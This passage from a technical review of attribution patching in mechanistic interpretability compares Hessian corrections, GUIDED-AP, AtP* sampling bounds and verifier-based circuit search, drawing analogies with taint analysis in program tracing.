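Taint labels can't cancel, so a tracker without a special rule wrongly marks z = x − x as depending on x. Adding the signed slopes, +1 and −1, correctly gives zero. The next table adds two cases where the terms don't fully cancel, with x changing from 1 to 3.

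| Computation | Taint label | Estimate from slopes | Actual change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = x − x | yes | 0 | 0 |
| z = x − 0.95x | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| z = x² − 2x | yes | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, the two terms have slopes of 2 and −2 at x = 1, so the estimate is zero, but x² grows faster than 2x as x increases. The taint label is correct in this case. In the second row, both methods are correct, but the signed sum is sensitive to small errors in the slopes. A 5% error in the second slope would reduce the estimate from 0.1 to 0.005 without changing the label.

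GradDrop takes absolute values before adding, which gives it some of the union's protection against cancellation. It also produces some of the union's false positives, such as a score above zero for a component with effects of +1.00 and −1.00. Keeping a separate label or score for each path would preserve more information.

### Should large opposing effects count as important?

Patching the component with effects of +1.00 and −0.95 changes the metric by 0.05, so by the intervention test it is less important than a component with a single effect of 0.10. This is the right ranking for someone who wants to predict what will happen if they change that component alone.

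Two different mechanisms can produce the same small patching effect. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the metric on the clean prompt, and replacing it reduces its contribution to zero. A later layer might cancel most of that contribution in the normal run, or it might contribute nothing in the normal run and compensate only when the component is replaced.

| | Later layer erases | Later layer compensates |
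|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 1.00 + 0 = 1.00 |
| Component removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Effect of removing the component | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | −0.05 | −1.00 |

Removing the component alone has a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +0.95 in both columns, so neither the patching effect nor the direct effect distinguishes the two mechanisms. With erasure, the component and the later layer together contribute very little, so there is a good case for ignoring them when explaining this output. With compensation, the component supplies the whole contribution in the normal run, so an explanation of how the model produced its answer should include it, even though the model could have produced that answer without it.

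Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the patching effect gives less weight to components that later layers compensate for, and that one could count these as further false negatives. They expect GradDrop to help somewhat, because one of its terms blocks the later layer's response. But a researcher who then patches each high-scoring component individually will still measure an effect of only 0.05 and may discard it.

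Ranking components by direct effect would keep this one, and computing direct effects for every component takes little compute and doesn't require attribution patching. But it would give zero to every component at an earlier token position and to any component that works only by supplying information to others. For a component whose direct effect is much larger than its total effect, the table suggests that a better test is to remove it together with the later layer that responds to it, and see whether the output changes much more than when the component is removed alone.

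## Linearization error from the rest of the network, and how to detect it

Saturation and sign cancellation are specific causes of linearization error. Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates the size of the error without first identifying its cause. The method keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion than attribution patching does.

### The second-order term

The slope measures how fast the metric changes at the clean activation, and the second derivative measures how fast the slope itself changes. For an activation with many entries, the second derivatives form a square table $H$, called the Hessian, with one number for every pair of entries. The linearization error is then

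$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the effect of the metric's curvature in the direction of the patch $\delta$. The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ contains the terms of third order and higher.

If the metric is $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ changes from 1 to 2, the slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2. The actual effect is 3, because the metric goes from 1 to 4. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. Adding it to the estimate gives exactly 3, because $a^2$ has no higher-order terms.

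The second-order term can also recover an effect that the gradient misses because slopes cancel. In the previous section's example, z = x² − 2x, the two slopes cancel at x = 1, but moving x to 3 raises z by 4. The second derivative is 2 and x changes by 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4.

An activation with 1,000 entries has a Hessian with a million, but the correction doesn't require computing them all:

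1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep a record of how the software computed it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$. The result is the ordinary attribution-patching estimate, a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass to find the slope of that number with respect to the activation. The result is $H\delta$, the *Hessian-vector product*.
4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$, halve it and add it to the estimate.

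Zhang and Wang measured running times 2.8 to 2.9 times those of plain attribution patching.

The correction works best for small changes. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path from the clean activation to the contrast activation, the remainder is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. For large changes, the remainder can exceed the correction itself. The multi-step version therefore divides $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and computes a new slope and Hessian-vector product at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

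In the two-key example from the section on saturation, the new query lowers the score difference d from 8 to −2, and the attention weight changes by −0.880. Attribution patching predicted −0.0034. One Hessian correction adds −0.017, for a total of −0.020, which is still about 44 times too small. Five steps do much better:

| Step in d | From the slope | From the curvature | Estimated change | True change |
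|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| 6 to 4 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.016 |
| 4 to 2 | −0.035 | −0.034 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| 2 to 0 | −0.210 | −0.160 | −0.370 | −0.381 |
| 0 to −2 | −0.500 | 0.000 | −0.500 | −0.381 |
| Total | −0.751 | −0.200 | −0.950 | −0.880 |

The total is slightly too large because the last step starts where the sigmoid is steepest and its curvature is zero. Each step takes two backward passes, so five steps take as many as ten steps of Integrated Gradients, which gave −0.82, an error of similar size. Zhang and Wang also found little difference between the methods with this many backward passes: the methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the Hessian correction did slightly better on the other two.

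### A score for unreliable estimates

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. The *reliability score* is its size relative to the attribution-patching estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

A higher score means a less reliable estimate, despite the score's name. The score is 0.5 for the $a^2$ example and about 5 for the two-key example. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, which would flag both.

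The score is high in the two-key example because the slope at d = 8 is as tiny as the curvature. At the flat ends of a sigmoid, slope and curvature shrink together, so the score stays close to half the size of the change. The score can therefore reveal saturation even when one correction barely improves the estimate.

The score can also be low when the error is large. If the swap starts at d = 0 and lowers d by 10, the curvature at the start is zero, so the score is zero. But attribution patching predicts a change of −2.5 in the weight, when the true change is −0.5. For an inactive ReLU neuron, the slope and curvature at the input are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, which flags the neuron, but the correction is also zero, so it leaves the estimate unchanged.

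They tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These rates imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were bad, compared with about 16% of all estimates.

The best threshold varies between experiments. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, correcting only the heads that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the compute. In a separate test on three models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%.

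### Does the error come from the component or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the linearization error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. They say that earlier repairs, including AtP\* and GIM, are incomplete because they use only the curvature at the component itself. As evidence, they compare $f''(z)$, the second derivative of a neuron's activation function $f$ at its input $z$, with the second derivative of the whole metric. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 in three model families, with a correlation of only 0.04. Using $f''(z)$ as the correction gave errors above 750%.

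This comparison doesn't show where the curvature comes from. If the neuron's output is $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(y)\,f''(z) + M''(y)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own function and the second from the rest of the network. If the rest of the network were linear, $M''(y)$ would be zero and all the curvature would be local. That curvature would equal $f''(z)$ multiplied by $M'(y)$, and $M'(y)$ differs between neurons in size and sign, so large gaps and a correlation near zero could still appear. A fair test of a local correction would include the factor $M'(y)$.

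Their appendix contains a better test. Patching a neuron's input has the same effect as patching its output, so the two estimates differ only in whether the linear approximation has to cover the neuron's own function. These are the median errors:

| Model | Input, attribution patching | Input, with one Hessian correction | Output, attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
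| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

Most of the error for neuron inputs disappears when the estimate starts from the neuron's output instead, so most of it is local. Scoring the output is also more accurate than correcting the input, and takes less computation.

The argument is stronger for attention heads because a head's output reaches the residual stream through a linear map, so any curvature must come from later computation. Zhang and Wang's estimates of $L_3$ in GPT-2 fall from a median of 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if later layers supply the curvature. Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend.

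The criticism of AtP\* is only partly right. AtP\*'s query-key fix recomputes the softmax instead of using curvature, so it gets the two-key weight exactly right, whereas one Hessian correction gives −0.020. But it doesn't correct errors from later layers, which the Hessian correction can reduce. A researcher could combine the two methods by recomputing the softmax and then applying the Hessian correction to the change in attention weights, but Zhang and Wang didn't test this.

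They compared their method with their own version of AtP\*. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for their AtP\* and 1.0% for the Hessian correction. However, they scored head outputs, which the query-key fix in AtP\* does not affect. They also describe the fix as a change to the backward pass through the softmax, which is not how Kramár and colleagues define it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the original AtP\* works.

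### What the correction achieved

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads on indirect object identification (names), factual completion, and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The main results are below, with dashes where they didn't run a method.

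| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |
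| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – | 89.5% |

The correction helped a lot with names in most models but little with facts. For names in Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, because the changes were too large for a second-order approximation. Five steps brought the error below its original level.

The paper's main table doesn't support the claim in its text that one correction reduces the top-five error on attention heads by 72% to 90%. Across the 14 combinations of model and task, the median reduction is about 26%. The error rises in one combination, falls by 92% in another, and falls by between 4% and 62% in the rest. The claimed figures instead match an appendix table of the median reduction over all heads. For facts in Pythia-410M, that reduction is 72%, while the error on the five most important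 heads falls by only 4%. The two measures probably differ because most heads barely change between prompts, so the second-order term captures nearly all of their error. The heads with the largest effects often change more, which leaves a larger remainder.

Part of the remaining error may come from a mismatch between the change being estimated and the change being measured, rather than from linearization. When a researcher moves one head at a time, Integrated Gradients must approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. But for names in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Combining the Hessian estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps gave an error of 17.6%, hardly better than five steps alone.

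Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) is an example of how the correction can help with ranking. It detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect of the model's 144 heads on indirect object identification.

| | Effect of L4H11 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With one Hessian correction | 0.404 | 12 |

Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. Without the correction, a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. In a model this small, though, patching all 144 heads takes only 144 forward passes per prompt.

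The correction hardly changed the overall order of the heads. On the same task, the Kendall rank correlation with the true order was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. The gains were mostly near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. On the years task in GPT-2, the average overlap with the true top five heads rose from 70.1% to 83.2% with five steps. On the MIB benchmark, five-step scores for edges gave better circuits than edge attribution patching, with or without Integrated Gradients, in five of six settings.

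GIM's low accuracy on single heads also made its rankings worse. For facts in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included only 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang don't consider this a refutation, because GIM is meant to find connections that together form a faithful circuit, not to predict the effect of patching one head. Their reply is fair, given the credit GIM assigns to backups.

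### Correcting a component can cost more than patching it

For a single component, the correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while activation patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Once the score has flagged a head, a researcher would therefore do better to patch it than to apply the correction. Zhang and Wang estimate that running Integrated Gradients on each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head takes less than a tenth as many passes.

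The Hessian correction therefore saves time only if one Hessian-vector product can serve many components. Their appendix proposes this. It computes the product for all components at once, with every component's change included in $\delta$, then reads off each component's share. But the share for component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

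and only the first term belongs to a patch of component $i$ alone. The others describe its interactions with components that the patch leaves unchanged.

In the example from the section on saturation, the metric was the product of two activations, and Integrated Gradients halved their effects because it moved both together. The shared Hessian-vector product also halves them. Attribution patching correctly predicts −1 for each activation, but the Hessian-vector product adds an interaction term of +0.5 to each prediction, making both −0.5.

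These interactions can be large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang et al., October 2026) measured the ratio of their combined strength to each head's own curvature for names in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77.2 among all 1,152. Flipping the signs of the changes at random and averaging over many runs cancels the interactions, but each run needs another Hessian-vector product. In the paper's timings, one product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

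### Learning corrections from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues, including both creators of the Hessian correction, propose using the computation for exact patches instead. Patching a component measures its true effect, which also gives the error in its attribution-patching estimate. Their method, GUIDED-AP, uses these errors to adjust the estimates for components it doesn't patch.

For one prompt pair and one layer of neurons, they allow 256 exact patches:

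1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, 64 in all, and record the errors.
3. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.
4. Add the median of the 64 errors to the estimate of every neuron that has not been patched.

If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.40, the median is −0.02 and the mean is +0.064. Four of the five estimates are slightly too high, so subtracting 0.02 improves most of them, while adding the mean would make all four worse.

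The method depends on errors having the same sign. In about half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign. The sample must also represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the highest-ranked neurons, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

Compared with patching the highest-ranked neurons for the same running time, GUIDED-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The next table shows the remaining error of several methods for names in Gemma-2-9B, as a share of the total effect.

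| Method | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the highest-ranked neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One Hessian correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer exactly.

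The time GUIDED-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the average error for names below 1%, patching alone needed 2,416 patches and took 16.4 seconds per layer, compared with 2.1 seconds for GUIDED-AP in the full experiment. For subject-verb agreement, patching alone needed only 32 patches and took 0.4 seconds, so GUIDED-AP was slower at 1.3 seconds. For facts, GUIDED-AP missed the 1% target with an error of 1.2%.

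These gains come mostly from small improvements to many estimates. The method adds the same number to every unpatched neuron, so it can't change their signed order. It will miss a neuron with a large effect and a tiny estimate unless the random sample includes that neuron, which has a chance of only 64 in 14,336, or about 0.4%. Both the method and patching the highest-ranked neurons found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

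A second version uses measurements from other prompts. On 50 calibration prompts, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads, mostly heads with large estimates. They added each measured head's average error to its average estimate over 100 new prompts. For facts, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without patching on the new prompts. For names in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, and for subject-verb agreement they found no clear gain.

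Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces its magnitude to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15. The calibration can overcorrect because it tends to measure a head on the prompts where the head's estimate is largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the failure on names.

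The calibration also takes time. In the cases where it helps, its benefit is projected to make up for that time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same time to patch the highest-ranked heads was better in every setting.

### A bound on the largest missed effect

Even with the reliability score or GUIDED-AP, an important component may remain near the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues developed a statistical test for such components as part of AtP\*. After setting aside the highest-ranked components, they patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a fixed probability $p$. Every run gives information about all the remaining components, because each one is either in the subset or out of it.

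For each component, they subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. If effects add up, this difference estimates the component's own patching effect. They then use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages from samples with different spreads, to ask whether the true effect could be as large as some value $\theta$:

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{\imath}_{+} - \bar{\imath}_{-}|}{s}.$$

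Here $\bar{\imath}_{+}$ and $\bar{\imath}_{-}$ are the two averages and $s$ is the standard error of their difference. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ that the test can rule out for every remaining component.

Suppose the subsets that include a component change the metric by 0.62 on average, and those without it by 0.12, a difference of 0.50. If the standard error is 0.05 and there are many samples, the researcher can be 99% confident that the component's effect is below about 0.62. Four times as many samples would halve the standard error and lower the bound to about 0.56.

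Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On a single prompt pair, the sampling found the largest missed component fairly early. On a set of many prompt pairs, there was no large miss, and the bound kept falling as they took more samples. The test is especially efficient for many prompt pairs because each run can use a different one, so it takes much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

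The bound relies on the assumption that effects are additive. If pairs of components interact, the estimated effect of a component is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. For example, if a component's true effect is 0.5, its interactions sum to −4 and $p$ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the bound could be far too low. A smaller $p$ reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more runs.

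The bound also applies to the signed average over prompts, so even a very low bound doesn't rule out a head whose effects on different prompts cancel out. A researcher could look for such heads by running the test on individual prompt pairs, but this loses the computation saved by sampling across them.

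## Which repairs from taint analysis transfer to transformers

A repair developed for taint tracking is worth carrying over to transformers if it meets three conditions:

- The failure it corrects has the same cause in a transformer as in a program.
- It doesn't depend on exact zeros, which are rare in a transformer, or on discrete instructions that always do the same thing.
- It takes less computation than patching every component, which would give the exact effects anyway.

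This section pairs repairs from taint analysis with transformer methods that work in similar ways. The pairings are interpretations and are not based on evidence that one field borrowed from the other.

### Exact rules for single operations

The value-based taint rule for AND uses the operands' values to remove labels that a cruder rule would keep. The query-key fix in AtP\* recomputes the softmax from the actual scores instead of relying on its slope. Both repairs replace a crude description of one operation with a more accurate one. This kind of repair transfers to transformers because the query-key fix needs no exact zeros and adds little computation.

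However, a precise rule corrects only the operation it covers. A tracker with precise rules for doubling and AND can still mislabel the result of x * 2 followed by AND 1, because the error comes from combining them. The same thing can happen in a transformer when one attention head feeds another. Suppose the two-key head from the section on saturation has weight $w$ on its first position, and a second head's score difference is $10w - 5$. Replacing the first head's query lowers $w$ from 0.9997 to 0.119, which lowers the second head's weight from 0.993 to 0.022.

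| | Change in first head's weight | Change in second head's weight |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.880 | −0.972 |
| Attribution patching | −0.0034 | −0.0002 |
| With the first softmax recomputed | −0.880 | −0.059 |

The repair makes the final estimate about 260 times larger, but the estimate is still more than 16 times too small because the second softmax is also saturated.

Taint researchers reduce this problem by writing rules for larger units. Yan and Yin give the example of Intel's cmpxchg instruction, which compares a register with a second value. If the two are equal, it overwrites the second value with a third; otherwise, it copies the second value into the register. Either way, the register ends up holding the original second value, so its final value doesn't depend on what it held before. A tracker that follows each step separately keeps the register's old label when the two values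 are equal, because nothing has overwritten the register. A single rule for the whole instruction removes that label.

A researcher could similarly recompute two whole layers exactly instead of one softmax. But recomputing more of the model takes more computation, and recomputing everything after the component is activation patching.

### Rules learned from measurements

TaintInduce learns a taint rule by changing an instruction's inputs and observing its outputs. GUIDED-AP patches a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for others. Neither requires working out the right rule by hand, and GUIDED-AP takes far less computation than patching everything.

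TaintInduce can learn the rule for an ADD instruction once and reuse it, because the instruction does the same thing in every program. The error of an attribution-patching estimate depends on the prompts, the task and the metric, so an error measured in one setting may not hold in another.

Zhang and colleagues did find regularities within a task. In GPT-2, the components' errors on one set of prompts correlated strongly with their errors on another, and four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On factual prompts, using their exact measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times more error than using the same measurements to correct attribution patching. So the errors follow patterns worth learning, but a researcher has to learn them again for each task, whereas a taint rule for ADD works in any program.

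The measurements can help choose which heads to patch even when the correction isn't useful. Suppose a head's error is +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half. The average correction is zero, but the head is still a good candidate for exact patching. Choosing what to patch requires only the size of the error, while correcting an estimate also requires its sign. When their measurements aren't representative, Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the correction for individual prompts and use the measurements only to choose heads.

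### Repairing only the suspect parts

DTA++ propagates labels only through the branches it identifies as causing under-tainting. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a similar procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix. A researcher scores every component with attribution patching, uses the reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and corrects only those. Selective correction makes sense if a few branches or components cause most of the error, as the four components in GPT-2 did.

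The flag is difficult to compute efficiently. As explained in the previous section, calculating a separate reliability score for a component takes more computation than patching it, and using a single calculation for all the components mixes their interactions into the scores.

A flag that takes less compute could solve this. The size of the estimate takes no extra compute, but it won't pick out a saturated component whose estimate is tiny. A score learned from other prompts might, though Zhang and colleagues project that it can take up to tens of thousands of prompts before choosing components this way saves more compute than it uses. Targeted repair transfers as a strategy, but researchers don't yet have a reliable flag that takes little compute.

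### Changing components in groups

A fuzzer that changes one input byte at a time and checks the branch conditions uses the same basic method as activation patching in a transformer. That method adds nothing new here, since attribution patching exists to avoid changing components one by one. Changing many bytes at once takes fewer runs, and this saving can transfer. If only one of 1,024 components matters, a researcher can patch half of them, see whether the metric moves, and keep halving the group that contains the effect. This takes 10 runs instead of 1,024.

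*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a similar search for circuits. The search removes a block of components, checks whether the rest still reproduces the model's output, and then tries a larger or smaller block. For 1,024 components it needs about 10 checks. But it guarantees only that the final circuit contains at least one component whose removal would break it, and many of the others may be unnecessary. A search that ensures every remaining component is needed may take on the order of a million checks.

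Patching components in groups can also hide their effects. If one component raises the metric by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, patching them together may change nothing. Fuzzers have the same problem. If a program tests whether two bytes are equal, changing both from 3 to 7 has no effect on the result. Kramár and colleagues reduce the risk by patching many random subsets, since for most pairs of components, some runs will patch one and not the other.

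### A separate label for every path

Yadegari and Debray removed some false labels by giving individual bits their own marks, so that the AND of a bit and its complement gets no label. The equivalent in a transformer would be to score every path from a component to the output separately, so that effects with opposite signs could not cancel. Merging several influences into one label or number loses information about how they are related, which causes similar failures in both settings. Separate scores would also help when the cancellation is only partial, whereas Yadegari and Debray's rule requires it to be exact.

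But there are far too many paths to patch one by one. If we describe a path only by the later layers it passes through, a first-layer component in the 36-layer Pythia-12B has $2^{35}$ paths, or about 34 billion. The number grows even faster with depth if we distinguish between heads. In GPT-2 Small, a path can go through one of a layer's 12 heads or bypass them, and then go through the MLP or bypass it, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 routes per layer. The 11 layers after the first give $26^{11}$ routes, or about 3.7 quadrillion, without counting token positions separately. By comparison, patching each of the model's 144 heads takes 144 forward passes.

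Coarser versions are computationally feasible. GradDrop blocks gradients through one layer at a time, and edge attribution patching separately scores each edge from a component to a later one that reads its output. Effects can still cancel downstream of that edge.

### Labelling when in doubt

When a cautious engineer can't tell whether an input affects a result, they write the taint rule to add the label. For example, Yan and Yin couldn't determine which input bits affect which output bits when taking the remainder after a division without analysing the values, so their basic rule labels every bit. This default prevents under-tainting but can cause over-tainting.

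A rule is *sound* if it never misses an influence. Yan and Yin define soundness by adapting noninterference, a principle first applied to operating systems that separate data by security level. A rule for an operation $f$ is sound if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that agree on every unlabelled bit, $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ agree on every bit of the result that the rule leaves unlabelled. This means that changing labelled data can't change unlabelled data.

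Yan and Yin need to consider only one-bit changes to find influences, because if a large change has an effect, at least one of the one-bit changes that make it up must have an effect too. Similarly, if moving an activation from one value to another changes the metric, the slope must be nonzero somewhere along the way. But a solver can check one-bit changes from every possible starting value, whereas attribution patching uses the slope only at the clean activation. Saturation can therefore make attribution patching miss an influence that a sound taint rule would detect.

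Soundness is a limited guarantee, however. A rule that labels everything is sound, and in a transformer sound labels would reach nearly every value, as the four-token example showed. The guarantee covers only the operations the program ran, not those it would have run if a branch had gone the other way. It also depends on an accurate model of the processor. For example, one instruction finds the lowest 1 bit in a number and has no defined result when the number is 0, so Yan and Yin had to assume that it changes nothing in that case.

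Not all applications need soundness. Yan and Yin cite Leakpoint, a tool whose rules for pointer arithmetic follow information flow only loosely. In tests, it identified memory errors as effectively as Memcheck, whose special rules Yan and Yin had proved sound.

### Proofs about a range of changes

A useful guarantee about a neural network has to limit the size of a change's effect, rather than rule out any effect at all. A researcher can ask for proof that no change within a given range moves the output by more than a given tolerance. Tools called neural network verifiers search for such proofs.

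The simplest way to get a bound is to replace each number with an interval. If the input to a ReLU neuron can be anything from −3 to 4, its output must be between 0 and 4. The slope at −3 is zero, but the interval still includes the effect of moving to 4. Intervals can be much too wide. If x is between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. The intervals don't record that both operands are the same x. Taint labels fail on this example for the same reason.

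Verifiers use tighter bounds and can split a range into smaller cases. In principle, they can find the exact answer for networks made of ReLUs and linear operations, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Hadad and colleagues find circuits by starting with the whole network and trying to remove each component in turn. They remove a component only if a verifier proves that the smaller circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a given range. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input and bound the difference between their outputs. They keep any component that the verifier can't prove unnecessary, much as a conservative taint rule keeps a label.

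They tested this on four small image networks. For comparison, they found circuits by checking only three sample images each, then used the verifier to test those circuits over the full range of small pixel changes. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits per network.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that passed | Size, sampled | Size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
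| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits passed, because the search removed a component only if the circuit would still pass without it. The sampled circuits took less than a third of a second each. Their failures may be less serious than they look, because the search keeps removing components until it reaches the tolerance, and a circuit can end up so close to the tolerance that a slight change pushes it over. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the winning digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed that test.

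Proven circuits grow when the proof must cover larger input changes, much as taint labels spread when tracking is more cautious. In their main test on digits, Hadad and colleagues let each input value change by up to 0.01. When they raised the limit to 0.05, the average proven circuit grew from about 16 of the 31 neurons to about 29. For aircraft taxiing, raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. A circuit that includes nearly every component is about as uninformative as a taint label on every value.

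A second guarantee is closer to activation patching. It requires the output to stay within the tolerance when all the components outside the circuit take the activations that any other input in the range would produce. Researchers usually find a circuit by setting removed components to zero or to their average value. Depending on the network, 33% to 63% of the circuits found this way met the stronger requirement.

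Even this guarantee can leave out a component with a large patching effect. A simplified version of a toy network from the same paper outputs v1 XOR v2 XOR v3, where v1 is one input bit, and v2 and v3 are both copies of another. The two copies cancel, so v1 alone reproduces the output, even if v2 and v3 both take their values from a different input. But patching v2 alone can flip the output, because v2 may then differ from v3. A sound taint rule would label the output as depending on v2.

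The proofs are also much too slow for language models. Proofs of the second kind took an average of about 90 minutes per circuit for the network with 72 filters, where patching every filter separately would take 72 forward passes. The extra time does yield a proof about a continuous range, which those passes wouldn't provide. None of the four networks is a transformer, and the largest has only 72 components.

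*When Attribution Patching Lies* bounds the error of a single estimate with less computation, but the bound depends on how fast the curvature changes between the clean and contrast activations. With that rate estimated from three points, the bound held for 82% of the component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is useful as a rough check but isn't a guarantee.

For large models, the nearest computationally feasible equivalent to soundness is the statistical bound on missed effects that Kramár and colleagues tried on Pythia-12B. It gives a level of confidence instead of a proof, and it assumes that effects are additive.

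### Circuits that change with the prompts

A taint rule gives the same labels each time the same program runs on the same input. Circuits depend much more on the researcher's choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients) on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and choosing a later year.

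In one test, 100 new sets of prompts were drawn from the original set, with repeats allowed, and a circuit was found for each. The circuits were compared by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
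| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two 100-edge circuits with an index of 0.561 would share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples.

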